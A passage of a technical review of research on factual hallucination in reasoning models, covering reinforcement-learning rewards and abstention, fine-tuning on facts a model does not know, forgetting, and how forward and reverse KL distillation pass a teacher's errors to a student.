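   On hard questions, updates are therefore rare and erratic.

2. To find the rare correct answer, the model has to keep trying many different ones. Its output must stay varied, which means that it produces more false answers along the way.

3. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so the expected update is zero and nothing pushes it to change. It stays confidently wrong.

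The variance $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 0.5$ and approaches zero as $p$ does, but the standard deviation grows relative to the mean. Their ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$. In the first step, Li and Ng call the variance extremely high when $p$ is small, which is true only of this relative noise. High relative noise at small $p$ fits Yang and colleagues' failure on SimpleQA.

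The second step describes what a model must do to learn, but doesn't prove that training makes it do so. The answers of Yang and colleagues' models became less varied, with more probability on the correct one. The third step explains why training might fail to correct a falsehood that the starting model already had. The argument therefore better explains why hallucinations survive reinforcement learning than why they would increase.

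It also leaves out a simpler way that such a reward can produce more false answers, which is by encouraging models to guess. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports this effect in maths, where standard reinforcement learning made models more likely to answer problems that have no answer. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, the models learned to recognise them with little loss of accuracy elsewhere, but a share of 50% could hurt performance on ordinary problems.

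### Checking each sentence of the trace

Li and Ng designed a method to address the problems they identified in their theory. It splits each reasoning trace into sentences and uses Vectara's detector, HHEM, to compare them with Wikipedia passages about the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither, as with "Wait, let me check." The method adds the average score to the reward for the final answer.

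The method also adjusts the advantage of individual sentences. Normally every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, training makes the whole trace less likely, including any true statements in it. Li and Ng reverse the sign for supported sentences, so the tokens in those sentences get +0.58 and become more likely. When an answer is correct but its trace contains a false sentence, they give that sentence's tokens a negative advantage.

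They applied this to three starting models, using about 2,000 multi-step factual questions and 8,000 maths problems. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, calculated as in their comparison of released models.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 61.8 → 41.6 | 52.0 → 17.0 | 60.5 → 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.3 → 46.0 | 61.6 → 35.3 | 68.0 → 50.0 |
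| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 73.6 → 58.9 | 63.3 → 32.9 | 87.8 → 58.0 |

Maths improved as well. The base Qwen model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 35.7% to 75.5%.

These are large gains, but the table compares each trained model only with its starting model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of checking sentences. The HaluEval gains may also come partly from fewer formatting failures, because the training rewarded the models for putting a usable answer between the required markers.

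The better control is a copy of the model trained on the same questions but rewarded only for its final answer. Li and Ng trained one from Qwen2.5-7B-Base and found that it did clearly worse on MATH-500 and HaluEval than the model trained with their own method, but they reported the comparison only as curves, without numbers. HaluEval accuracy improved as the number of factual training questions rose to 2,000, but the results with 4,000 and 8,000 were mediocre.

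### Rewarding abstention

Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, also checked the facts in each trace, but they gave the model credit for declining to answer. Their reward has three parts:

- the model gets 1 point for using the required format and loses 1 for not using it;
- it gets 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for abstaining, and loses 1 for a wrong answer;
- it gets the share of the trace's factual claims, between 0 and 1, that a judge model finds supported by Wikipedia text.

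Ignoring the first and last parts of the reward, a model that is right with probability $q$ has an expected reward of $2q - (1-q)$ for answering and 1 for abstaining, so it should answer only if $q > 2/3$. Other rewards give different thresholds. *TruthRL* (2025) argues that ordinary right-or-wrong rewards don't teach a model when to abstain, and Ren and colleagues included its reward in their experiments.

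| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong, as for DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| *TruthRL* | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| *KnowRL* | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| *KnowRL* with abstention penalised | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0% |

Ren and colleagues applied the methods to two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters: DeepSeek's distilled Qwen student and Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, which they chose to represent models trained by reinforcement learning. In an imitation arm, the model learned from correct traces and answers that DeepSeek-R1 had written for the same training questions. This arm makes the experiment the closest test of how imitation and reinforcement learning affect a model that writes traces. The test used 300 SimpleQA questions, and the counts for the DeepSeek student were calculated from the published percentages.

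| DeepSeek student, 300 SimpleQA questions | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 5 | 234 | 61 |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1's traces | 23 | 250 | 27 |
| Reinforcement learning, *TruthRL* reward | 4 | 183 | 113 |
| Reinforcement learning, *KnowRL* reward | 5 | 173 | 122 |

Imitation made the student abstain less than half as often, so it gave more correct answers and more false ones. Reinforcement learning with the *KnowRL* reward removed 61 false answers and added 61 abstentions without changing the number of correct answers. The Skywork model followed a similar pattern. Imitation raised its correct answers from 7 to 30 and its false answers only slightly, from 229 to 232, while the *KnowRL* reward cut false answers to 181, with 6 correct answers.

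A second evaluation, which averaged five sampled answers per question, found changes in the same direction. The DeepSeek student's rate of false answers rose from 62.5% to 82.5% after imitation and fell to 48.3% with the *KnowRL* reward. But the untrained student's rate was 78.0% in the first evaluation and 62.5% in the second, so the size of each effect depends heavily on how the answers are sampled.

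Ren and colleagues conclude that the training teaches a model where its knowledge ends. If so, the model should mostly abstain on questions it would have got wrong, and its remaining answers should be right more often. SimpleQA is a poor test of this because the models know almost none of the answers. On a Chinese version of the test, in the five-sample evaluation, the Skywork model's abstentions rose from 35.0% to 68.3% and its correct answers fell from 7.1% to 3.3%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted went from 11.0% to 10.3%. The model had become more cautious in general but no better at telling which questions it could answer.

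Checking the facts in the trace also did less than the abstention credit. Ren and colleagues trained versions of the DeepSeek student with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward used | False answers on SimpleQA | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 74.0% | 24.0% |
| Format and trace facts | 80.7% | 17.3% |
| Format and final answer, with credit for abstaining | 60.7% | 37.3% |
| All three parts | 57.7% | 40.7% |
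| All three parts, abstention penalised | 78.7% | 20.3% |

Adding the fact check to the reward for the final answer lowered false answers by only 3 percentage points, or nine questions. On the Chinese test, adding it raised false answers from 41.0% to 58.3%. When Ren and colleagues penalised abstention, the model at first abstained more, probably to avoid mistakes, but later learned to guess.

### One model before and after each stage

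Chen and colleagues also tested their model, which began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, between its imitation and reinforcement stages. They used 3,000 questions for imitation and 4,000 for reinforcement. For the imitation stage, the starting model itself, rather than a stronger teacher, wrote ten answers with traces to each question, following two handwritten examples. They then trained it on the answer to each question that had the highest share of supported claims.

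The table averages results over six sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the starting model's.

| Stage | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
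| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Imitation made the answers more reliable but less detailed. Reinforcement learning then raised reliability by another 12 points and restored the lost detail. The difference between the two methods was greatest on questions chosen to be hard for leading models, where the share of supported claims rose from 22.2% to 26.6% after imitation and to 54.8% after reinforcement learning. DPO was almost as reliable on average, but the judge favored its answers much less.

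Chen and colleagues' reward can include a bonus for detail, but the model in the table was trained with that bonus set to zero. With a substantial bonus, the model gave 44.2 supported claims per answer instead of 29.0, but unsupported claims also rose, from 10.8 to 17.0, and the judge preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time.

They don't report how often the model declined to answer. In a long answer, a model can be cautious by leaving out a doubtful detail. In one of the handwritten examples, the writer can't recall how many people died at a rally and decides to write "multiple casualties". When asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the trained model similarly left out the founder and the number of annual emergency visits, both of which the starting model had invented.

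Ren and colleagues' starting models may provide a more direct test of what reinforcement learning does to a distilled student. Skywork appears to have made its model by applying reinforcement learning on maths and code to the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student. If so, the two models' scores before Ren and colleagues trained them further measure the student before and after Skywork's reinforcement learning.

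| Test and measure | DeepSeek student | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, false answers | 78.0% | 76.3% |
| SimpleQA, abstentions | 20.3% | 21.3% |
| Chinese SimpleQA, false answers | 68.3% | 67.0% |
| Chinese SimpleQA, abstentions | 25.7% | 24.0% |

Chance alone could produce differences this large with 300 questions. A test this small could miss a change of less than about 7 points, and neither model knew many of the answers. But it would have shown a large improvement, and reinforcement learning on maths and code doesn't seem to have produced one.

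## Fine-tuning on facts the student does not know

Imitating DeepSeek's dataset lowered the factual accuracy of several students. The leading explanation is that DeepSeek-R1 can store many facts that its much smaller students cannot. Suppose the teacher's output gives a minor politician's birth year as 1871, a date to which the student assigned almost no probability. Training corrects such tokens most strongly, and the student may learn to name a date whenever a question calls for one. It may also memorise this date and, in doing so, damage facts it already had.

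### Sorting facts by what the model knows

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and questions from EntityQuestions. To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They then used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

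| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

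They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown questions and tested each copy on questions outside the training data.

The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best accuracy, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the model had learned few of them, and removing them from the data made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned everything, and accuracy had fallen further the more Unknown questions the data contained. A straight line fitted the results well:

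$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|},$$

where $|D|$ is the size of the dataset and each $N$ counts the examples the model has learned so far. A model that had learned a dataset of known facts would score 44.2%, and one that had learned only Unknown facts would score 28.6%.

The model began to miss some questions it had reliably answered correctly. In the copy trained only on Unknown facts, accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from that data, so training on the locations of towns could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support.

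One remedy was to replace the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". In a dataset split evenly between known and Unknown facts, this changed the results after 50 passes as follows (percentages are calculated from the published scores).

| Training answers for Unknown questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

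The model's correct answers fell by about 4 points and its wrong answers by about 40. The experiment tested one model on short answers, without asking it to reason.

### New facts that disturb old ones

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (April 2026) and treated it as forgetting. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B, and they also tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the starting model of DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter student.

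When the model was fine-tuned on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones, its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% within one or two passes, while it was learning the answer format. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. A copy trained only on known facts showed no such fall. The larger models lost 11 to 12 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell further on facts it had known less firmly, from about 64% to 43%.

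| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | New facts learned | Old facts still right |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | | 95.8% |
| Known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| The same, changing only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| The same, with self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

In self-distillation, the model is its own teacher. Kaplan and colleagues trained a model for one pass on known facts, froze a copy, and continued training on the full mixture of known and new facts with a penalty for moving away from the copy's token probabilities (a forward KL penalty). The model kept most of the old facts and learned nearly all the new ones. However, the copy must run alongside the model during training, and a stronger penalty slows the learning of new facts. Penalizing changes to the parameters worked much less well.

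Changing only the attention layers protects old facts because the model learns almost no new ones. It also somewhat lowers answer quality on other tasks. When models were fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, a judge model preferred the attention-only model's answers 47.2% of the time, compared with 50.5% for standard fine-tuning and 52.3% for self-distillation. Training only on known facts lowered the model's accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from around 16% to under 5%.

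To find out why new facts cause forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented places and the countries they were in. Some had names assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points with the realistic names and by at most 4 points with the codes. With 10,000 facts, names that mixed the two styles caused intermediate amounts of forgetting, which increased with how closely the model's internal representations of the names resembled those of real cities.

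Their explanation treats each fact as a link between a subject and an answer, all stored in the same parameters. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also moves the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the two places' representations. If $\rho_{jh}$ is the overlap between new subject $j$ and old subject $h$, then

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j \rho_{jh}^2,$$

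where $m_h$ is the right answer's lead over its closest rival, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d$ is the dimension of the representations and $g$ is a decreasing function. Learning 100 times as many new facts with the same overlap multiplies the denominator by 10, so an old fact needs ten times the lead to be equally safe. The formula explains why weakly held facts go first, but it predicts only which facts suffer more, and not how many points a model will lose. Related work summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also found that a model gives newly learned answers more probability in unrelated contexts.

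Kaplan and colleagues argue that a general habit of answering can't explain the forgetting, because the names and the codes gave the model equal practice at stating facts it didn't know. Their argument holds for facts the model already knew, but a habit of guessing would mostly show up on questions the model could never answer, and their measure leaves those out.

### Removing the claims a model cannot recall

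*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., August 2026) does include refusals, and it used ordinary assistant answers instead of one-line facts. The training data were 3,468 prompts with responses written by volunteers. In the main method, Recall Rewrite, GPT-5-mini split each response into separate claims and wrote five questions about each claim that required knowledge. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a supporting answer and at most two got a contradicting one. About 79% of the claims passed. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the response without the claims that failed, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

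Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the original and rewritten responses and asked each version about 500 people with Wikipedia pages (Biography) and 500 varied subjects (WildHalu). They also tried UNIT-cut, a method that takes less computation and removes claims with a low probability under the base model. The figures for unsupported claims in this table are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

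| Test | Training responses | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biography | Original | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 4 |
| Biography | UNIT-cut | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 3 |
| Biography | Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 252 |
| WildHalu | Original | 8,059 | about 2,500 | 2 |
| WildHalu | UNIT-cut | 8,111 | about 1,900 | 0 |
| WildHalu | Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | about 1,200 | 55 |

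Recall Rewrite removed more than three quarters of the unsupported claims in the biographies and half of the supported ones. One of the paper's main scores for Biography rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but that score counts a refusal as fully supported, so the 252 refusals account for 50 of the 76.4 points. UNIT-cut removed fewer unsupported claims but almost no supported ones.

Recall Rewrite had other drawbacks. The model refused more unanswerable questions, but also more answerable ones. It refused 30 of 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average score over four general tests fell by less than a point. Preparing the data takes ten answers and ten checks for each claim, and Becker and colleagues consider the method more useful for diagnosis than for large training sets.

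The method comparison can't show that unknown claims caused the harm, because the rewritten data also contained more refusals. So Becker and colleagues trained three more versions, each with the same prompts, 1,777 examples and the same 302 refusals, and varied only the share of known claims among those that required knowledge.

| Known claims in training | Biography: claims supported | Biography: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals |
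|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 | 84.7% | 97 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 | 78.7% | 45 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 | 79.0% | 22 |

The gain came almost entirely between 50% and 100%, whereas Gekhman and colleagues found a linear trend. The refusals may explain this difference. All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the model with no unknown claims in its training answers had data that followed a consistent rule, to answer with what it knew and otherwise refuse. The data for the other two mixed refusals with confident answers that were equally beyond the models' knowledge. Response length also differed, averaging 16.5 claims in the known-only version and 12.6 in the unknown-only version.

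### How much factual text the DeepSeek students saw

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can explain the DeepSeek students' losses only if their training data, which was mostly maths and code, contained many such facts. The breakdown in *DeepSeek-R1* gives the number of samples and their average length, from which the token shares can be calculated.

| Category | Samples | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
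|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 395,285 | 49.1% | 55.9% |
| Code | 211,129 | 26.2% | 36.4% |
| Science and engineering | 10,124 | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Logic | 10,395 | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| General | 177,812 | 22.1% | 5.9% |

DeepSeek doesn't say how many of the general samples were factual questions. If every general sample contained 16.5 claims, like the known-only responses in Becker and colleagues' experiment, the category would contain about 2.9 million claims. Their filter removed about one claim in eight for a 4-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a small student would have been trained on about 350,000 claims it couldn't recall. This estimate is rough and probably too high, because the category also includes poems and translations, which make few factual claims.

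Even a tenth of that number would exceed the 8,000 new facts that lowered the score of Kaplan and colleagues' model by 15 points. But that model was trained on its facts many times, while DeepSeek's students made only two or three passes over their data. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, unknown facts were still harmless after 5 to 10 passes. Unless the same facts recurred across many samples, the students probably memorised few of them. They could still have picked up the habit of answering, which doesn't require memorising any particular fact.

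DeepSeek's quality checks wouldn't have prevented either kind of harm. Human annotators verified the accuracy of some of the general samples, but accurate samples can still contain facts the student doesn't know.

The maths and code samples also contain things a student may not know, such as the names of theorems and library functions. Becker and colleagues count this kind of procedural knowledge as claims. It is not known whether learning it damages recall of people and dates. If Kaplan and colleagues are right, it should do little harm, because library functions have little in common with footballers or towns.

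### Traces about factual questions

Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas (2025), in *Follow the Path*, found that fine-tuning on a strong teacher's reasoning about factual questions often made students better, which suggests that unfamiliar facts are not always harmful. They posed 3,519 questions from ComplexWebQuestions, whose answers require combining several facts, to QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and kept the 3,434 reasoning traces that ended in a correct answer.

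For a second set of traces, they searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for the shortest chains of relations linking each question's subject to its answer, and gave the teachers these chains along with the question. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 65%, and this set had 3,886 traces. They fine-tuned eight small and medium-sized chat models on each set for five passes. The table gives the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models, in percent, before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning on the ordinary traces, and after fine-tuning on the traces made with database chains.

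| Size (billions of parameters) | ComplexWebQuestions | Mintaka | SimpleQA | WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.5 / 19.0 / 20.9 | 13.1 / 17.8 / 20.2 | 2.3 / 2.2 / 3.5 | 17.3 / 28.6 / 30.2 |
| 1.5 | 23.4 / 25.5 / 26.3 | 31.6 / 29.4 / 30.1 | 3.1 / 3.8 / 3.5 | 36.0 / 36.0 / 35.6 |
| 3 | 31.7 / 36.3 / 33.0 | 39.6 / 49.5 / 44.4 | 4.4 / 5.3 / 4.5 | 46.6 / 48.3 / 40.6 |
| 7 | 37.6 / 40.1 / 40.8 | 54.8 / 57.6 / 55.1 | 7.0 / 6.7 / 5.3 | 58.0 / 51.7 / 49.2 |
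| 14 | 39.2 / 45.1 / 45.4 | 62.4 / 67.8 / 65.4 | 6.8 / 8.2 / 7.9 | 59.9 / 56.2 / 55.8 |
| 32 | 42.8 / 47.1 / 47.7 | 67.4 / 68.0 / 68.2 | 8.7 / 9.4 / 7.8 | 62.1 / 56.3 / 57.6 |

Every model improved on new questions from ComplexWebQuestions, the source of the training questions, and most improved on Mintaka. On WebQSP, the three largest models lost 4 to 9 points. The paper's headline gain of 6 to 14 points for the 32-billion-parameter model is based on counting a question as correct if any of 16 attempts is right, so it is an upper bound on what a user would see.

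Part of the improvement comes from writing a trace at all. When Zhang and colleagues asked the 32-billion-parameter model to think step by step before any fine-tuning, it scored 9.9% on SimpleQA, higher than either fine-tuned version. They report only accuracy, so it is unclear whether false answers also fell.

The database chains provide an unplanned test of the unknown-fact mechanism. They let the teachers write correct traces for questions they would otherwise have got wrong, and a fact that DeepSeek-R1 can't recall is very likely unknown to a much smaller student. Seven of the eight models did worse on SimpleQA after training on these traces than after training on the ordinary ones. The gap is clearly larger than chance for only two of them, the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the two sets of traces also differed in length. Still, students trained on the more accurate text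 were slightly worse on obscure facts, which is the direction expected under this mechanism.

### False claims in a model's own traces

Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found a related risk in reinforcement learning, even though it reinforces only text that the model wrote itself. They trained six open models, including the distillation-only Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on 3,609 TriviaQA questions, rewarding only the final answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged that 27% to 46% of the sentences in the traces contained a false fact.

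Atmakuru and Goyal collected false facts from traces that had earned a reward and turned them into multiple-choice questions. During the rest of training, the models became 4.0 points more likely on average to choose the false fact. This likelihood barely changed for false facts from questions outside the training data. It rose just as much for false facts that the model had later retracted in the same trace. Choosing a false option from a list doesn't mean that a model would state it unprompted, but the probability of the model writing these claims also rose.

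DeepSeek's filter for its reasoning samples also checked mainly the final answer, so false claims could have passed into the students' training text. A student learns to imitate its teacher's false claims, whereas reinforcement learning strengthens false claims the model made itself. Atmakuru and Goyal found the effect strongest on the hardest questions, where a model is most likely to be guessing.

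### The missing experiment

If unfamiliar claims cause the damage, a student should lose more factual accuracy when its teacher's traces contain more claims it can't recall, even if the traces are equally long and correct. Nobody has tested this on a reasoning model. Kaplan and colleagues used only models that don't reason, and Becker and colleagues list reasoning-heavy prompts among the settings they left untested. To test it directly, researchers could sort the claims in a set of traces by whether the student can recall them, train one copy of the student on traces with only known claims and another on traces with many unknown ones, and count each copy's correct answers, false answers and abstentions.

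Existing datasets allow an easier test of whether unfamiliar facts are the main cause of the lost accuracy. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, describes a Hugging Face dataset of 220,000 maths problems with two to four DeepSeek-R1 traces each, and another group's dataset of 894,000 samples covering maths, code and science. A student trained only on the maths traces would see few unfamiliar people, places or dates, so it should keep most of its factual accuracy if unfamiliar facts are the main cause. If it lost as much as R1-Distill-Llama-8B did, the main cause would have to be something else about imitating long traces.

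## Whether students copy a teacher's specific errors

A student can also copy a false answer from its teacher. For example, a teacher's text might say a minor politician was born in 1871, when the true year is 1874. A student that later answers 1871 has copied the teacher's error, while one that answers 1868 has learned only to name a year. Developers could prevent copied errors by checking the teacher's text for false facts, but the student could still invent its own.

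Whether a teacher's error reaches the student depends partly on how the training measures the gap between the two models.

### Forward and reverse KL

At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token $v$ a probability $P_T(v)$ and the student gives it a probability $P_S(v)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. It has two versions, depending on whose probabilities supply the weights:

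$$\text{forward KL} = \sum_v P_T(v)\,\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_S(v)}, \qquad \text{reverse KL} = \sum_v P_S(v)\,\log\frac{P_S(v)}{P_T(v)}.$$

Forward KL is large when the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher often generates. Reverse KL gives almost no weight to a token that the student almost never generates.

Written-trace distillation reduces forward KL, because its loss, averaged over many teacher samples, equals the forward KL plus a term that doesn't depend on the student. On-policy distillation usually reduces reverse KL, although developers can also apply forward KL to text the student generated.

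Suppose the teacher writes a certain wrong token 20% of the time and the student writes it 0.07% of the time. If there is only one alternative token, the forward KL is 0.95 and the reverse KL is 0.22. Both are zero only when the two models agree exactly, so a student that fully minimized either one would make all the same errors as its teacher. Real training stops well short of that, and how quickly the student picks up an error depends on which KL it is trained to minimize.

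### An error planted in the teacher

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, planted an error of known frequency in several teachers and measured how often their students made the same error. Each prompt listed eight items, such as products found by a shopping search, and the model had to return a list with a score for each. They fine-tuned the teachers on examples in which one list in five stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then ended the list early in 19–22% of their samples, while the students did so in at most one of 808 samples.

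Each student was distilled in three ways. Written-trace distillation used samples from the teacher. The two on-policy versions used forward KL and reverse KL, and each ran for 42 updates, with 128 prompts per update. The table shows the rise in the student's error rate in percentage points. In its last two rows, the planted error was a repeated item ID.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Written-trace | On-policy, forward KL | On-policy, reverse KL |
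|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 19.8 | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.2 | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 20.5 | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 23.2 | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 22.6 | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 20.0 | 23.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, repeated ID | 20.1% | 18.5 | 19.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, repeated ID | 18.8% | 21.3 | 14.3 | 0 |

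Students distilled on written traces made the error at about the teacher's rate in every row. Their training ran longer than the on-policy versions and started from a model that had not yet learned the task, so the columns aren't perfectly matched. In a closer comparison, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen3 student on the teacher's samples, using the same starting point, number of steps and learning rate (which sets the size of each update) as the reverse-KL runs. The error rate still rose by 10.1 points.

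Reverse KL moved the students' scores towards the teacher's faster than forward KL did, but it had almost no effect on when the students ended the list.

### Why a rare error moves slowly

Let $p$ be the student's probability of making the error at the point where it could occur, $q$ the teacher's probability, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The student's tendency to make the error is easiest to track as log-odds, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Li and colleagues derive how fast $z$ moves each time training reaches that point:

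$$\text{reverse KL: } \dot z = 2\eta\, p(1-p)\left(\log\frac{q}{1-q} - \log\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \text{forward KL: } \dot z = 2\eta\,(q-p).$$

With $q = 0.2$, $p = 0.0007$ and $\eta = 1$, the teacher's log-odds are $-1.39$ and the student's are $-7.26$, a gap of 5.88. For reverse KL, $p(1-p)$ is 0.0007, so the push is $2 \times 0.0007 \times 5.88 \approx 0.008$. For forward KL, the push is $2 \times (0.2 - 0.0007) \approx 0.4$, almost 50 times as strong. If the student already made the error 10% of the time, the pushes would be much closer, at 0.146 for reverse KL and 0.200 for forward KL.

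The factor $p$ appears because reverse KL weights tokens in proportion to how often the student writes them. A student that rarely makes the error therefore gets little training on it, however often the teacher makes it.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by making reverse KL's push as strong as forward KL's at the one point where the list could end early, and changing nothing else. The error then appeared in about 20% of the Qwen3 student's samples and 24% of the Llama student's. Even tripling the push there passed some of the error on to the Qwen3 student.

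The equations predict which measure passes on the error and where the student ends up, but not how fast it gets there. They predicted a rise of 1.7 points for the Qwen3 student under reverse KL, but Li and colleagues saw none. The equations also predicted that no run would acquire the error within 210 steps, but three of eight did. Every update changes shared parameters, so training on other tokens can make the error easier or harder to acquire, and equations for a single decision leave out this effect.

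### When reverse KL lets errors through

Those three runs ended with the error in 17–20% of samples, about the teacher's rate, while the other five stayed near zero. Two of eight Olmo runs and one of 24 Llama runs also learned the error on the same task. Li and colleagues therefore describe reverse KL as delaying a rare error rather than preventing it.

The delay disappears if the student already makes the error occasionally. A Qwen3 student that closed the list early in 0.11% of its samples gained 11.7 points within 42 steps under reverse KL, while one that did so in 0.05% gained only 1.0. For a larger student, the threshold was between 0.09% and 0.33%. By analogy, reverse KL would readily strengthen a popular misconception that the student already repeats sometimes, but would be slow to pass on a false date the student had never produced.

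This could matter for Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba trained first on text written by larger models and then by on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues count Qwen3 among the recent models distilled with reverse KL. Training on the larger models' text might have given the student a small chance of repeating some of their errors, and the reverse-KL phase could then have raised that chance, but nobody has tested this.

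An experiment on maths problems also suggests caution about relying on the delay. It used roughly 57 times as much training as the main experiments, measured as learning rate times prompts times steps. Li and colleagues listed phrases typical of the teacher, including 1,248 that did not appear in 1,024 samples from the student before training. By the end, the student had closed 97% of the gap to the teacher on the median phrase in that group. These phrases were natural habits of wording, often made of words the student already used, so they may be easier to learn than a planted mistake.

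### The teacher's error or the student's own

Closing a list early is a mistake of form. Two further experiments tested mistakes of content, which are closer to a false factual claim.

One teacher wrote database queries and sometimes changed the number of rows to return from one to two. The query still ran but gave a different answer. A one-digit change can also make a date wrong. The teacher made this error in 12.9% of the relevant samples. On the standard training prompts, a student trained with forward KL reached 12.8% after 84 steps, while one trained with reverse KL never made the error, even after 210 steps.

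The other experiment is the closest test so far of whether students copy a teacher's particular falsehood. Li and colleagues trained a teacher to replace the seventh item's ID with the same made-up ten-token ID, which it did in 18.5% of its samples. After 42 steps of on-policy training, neither version of the student had written that ID in any of 2,400 samples. In 12.3% of its samples, however, the forward-KL student replaced a real ID with one that appeared nowhere in the prompt. It had learned to invent an ID where its teacher did, but not to copy the teacher's specific one.

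The training explains why. A real ID continues with digits after its first two characters, but the teacher's invented ID departs from that pattern at the third token. Forward KL made the teacher's third token far more likely, raising its log-probability by 22.4, but raised the log-probability of each later token by at most 2.1. In on-policy training, the student practises the later tokens only after writing the teacher's third token itself, which it rarely did.

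A second query-writing teacher produced a similar result. It sometimes added a fixed sentence after the query, although the prompt asked for the query alone. The forward-KL student learned to keep writing after the query, but none of its 1,444 samples with this error contained the teacher's sentence. By contrast, a student that already wrote the sentence occasionally before distillation wrote it more often under reverse KL, with the exact wording in 500 of 503 cases.

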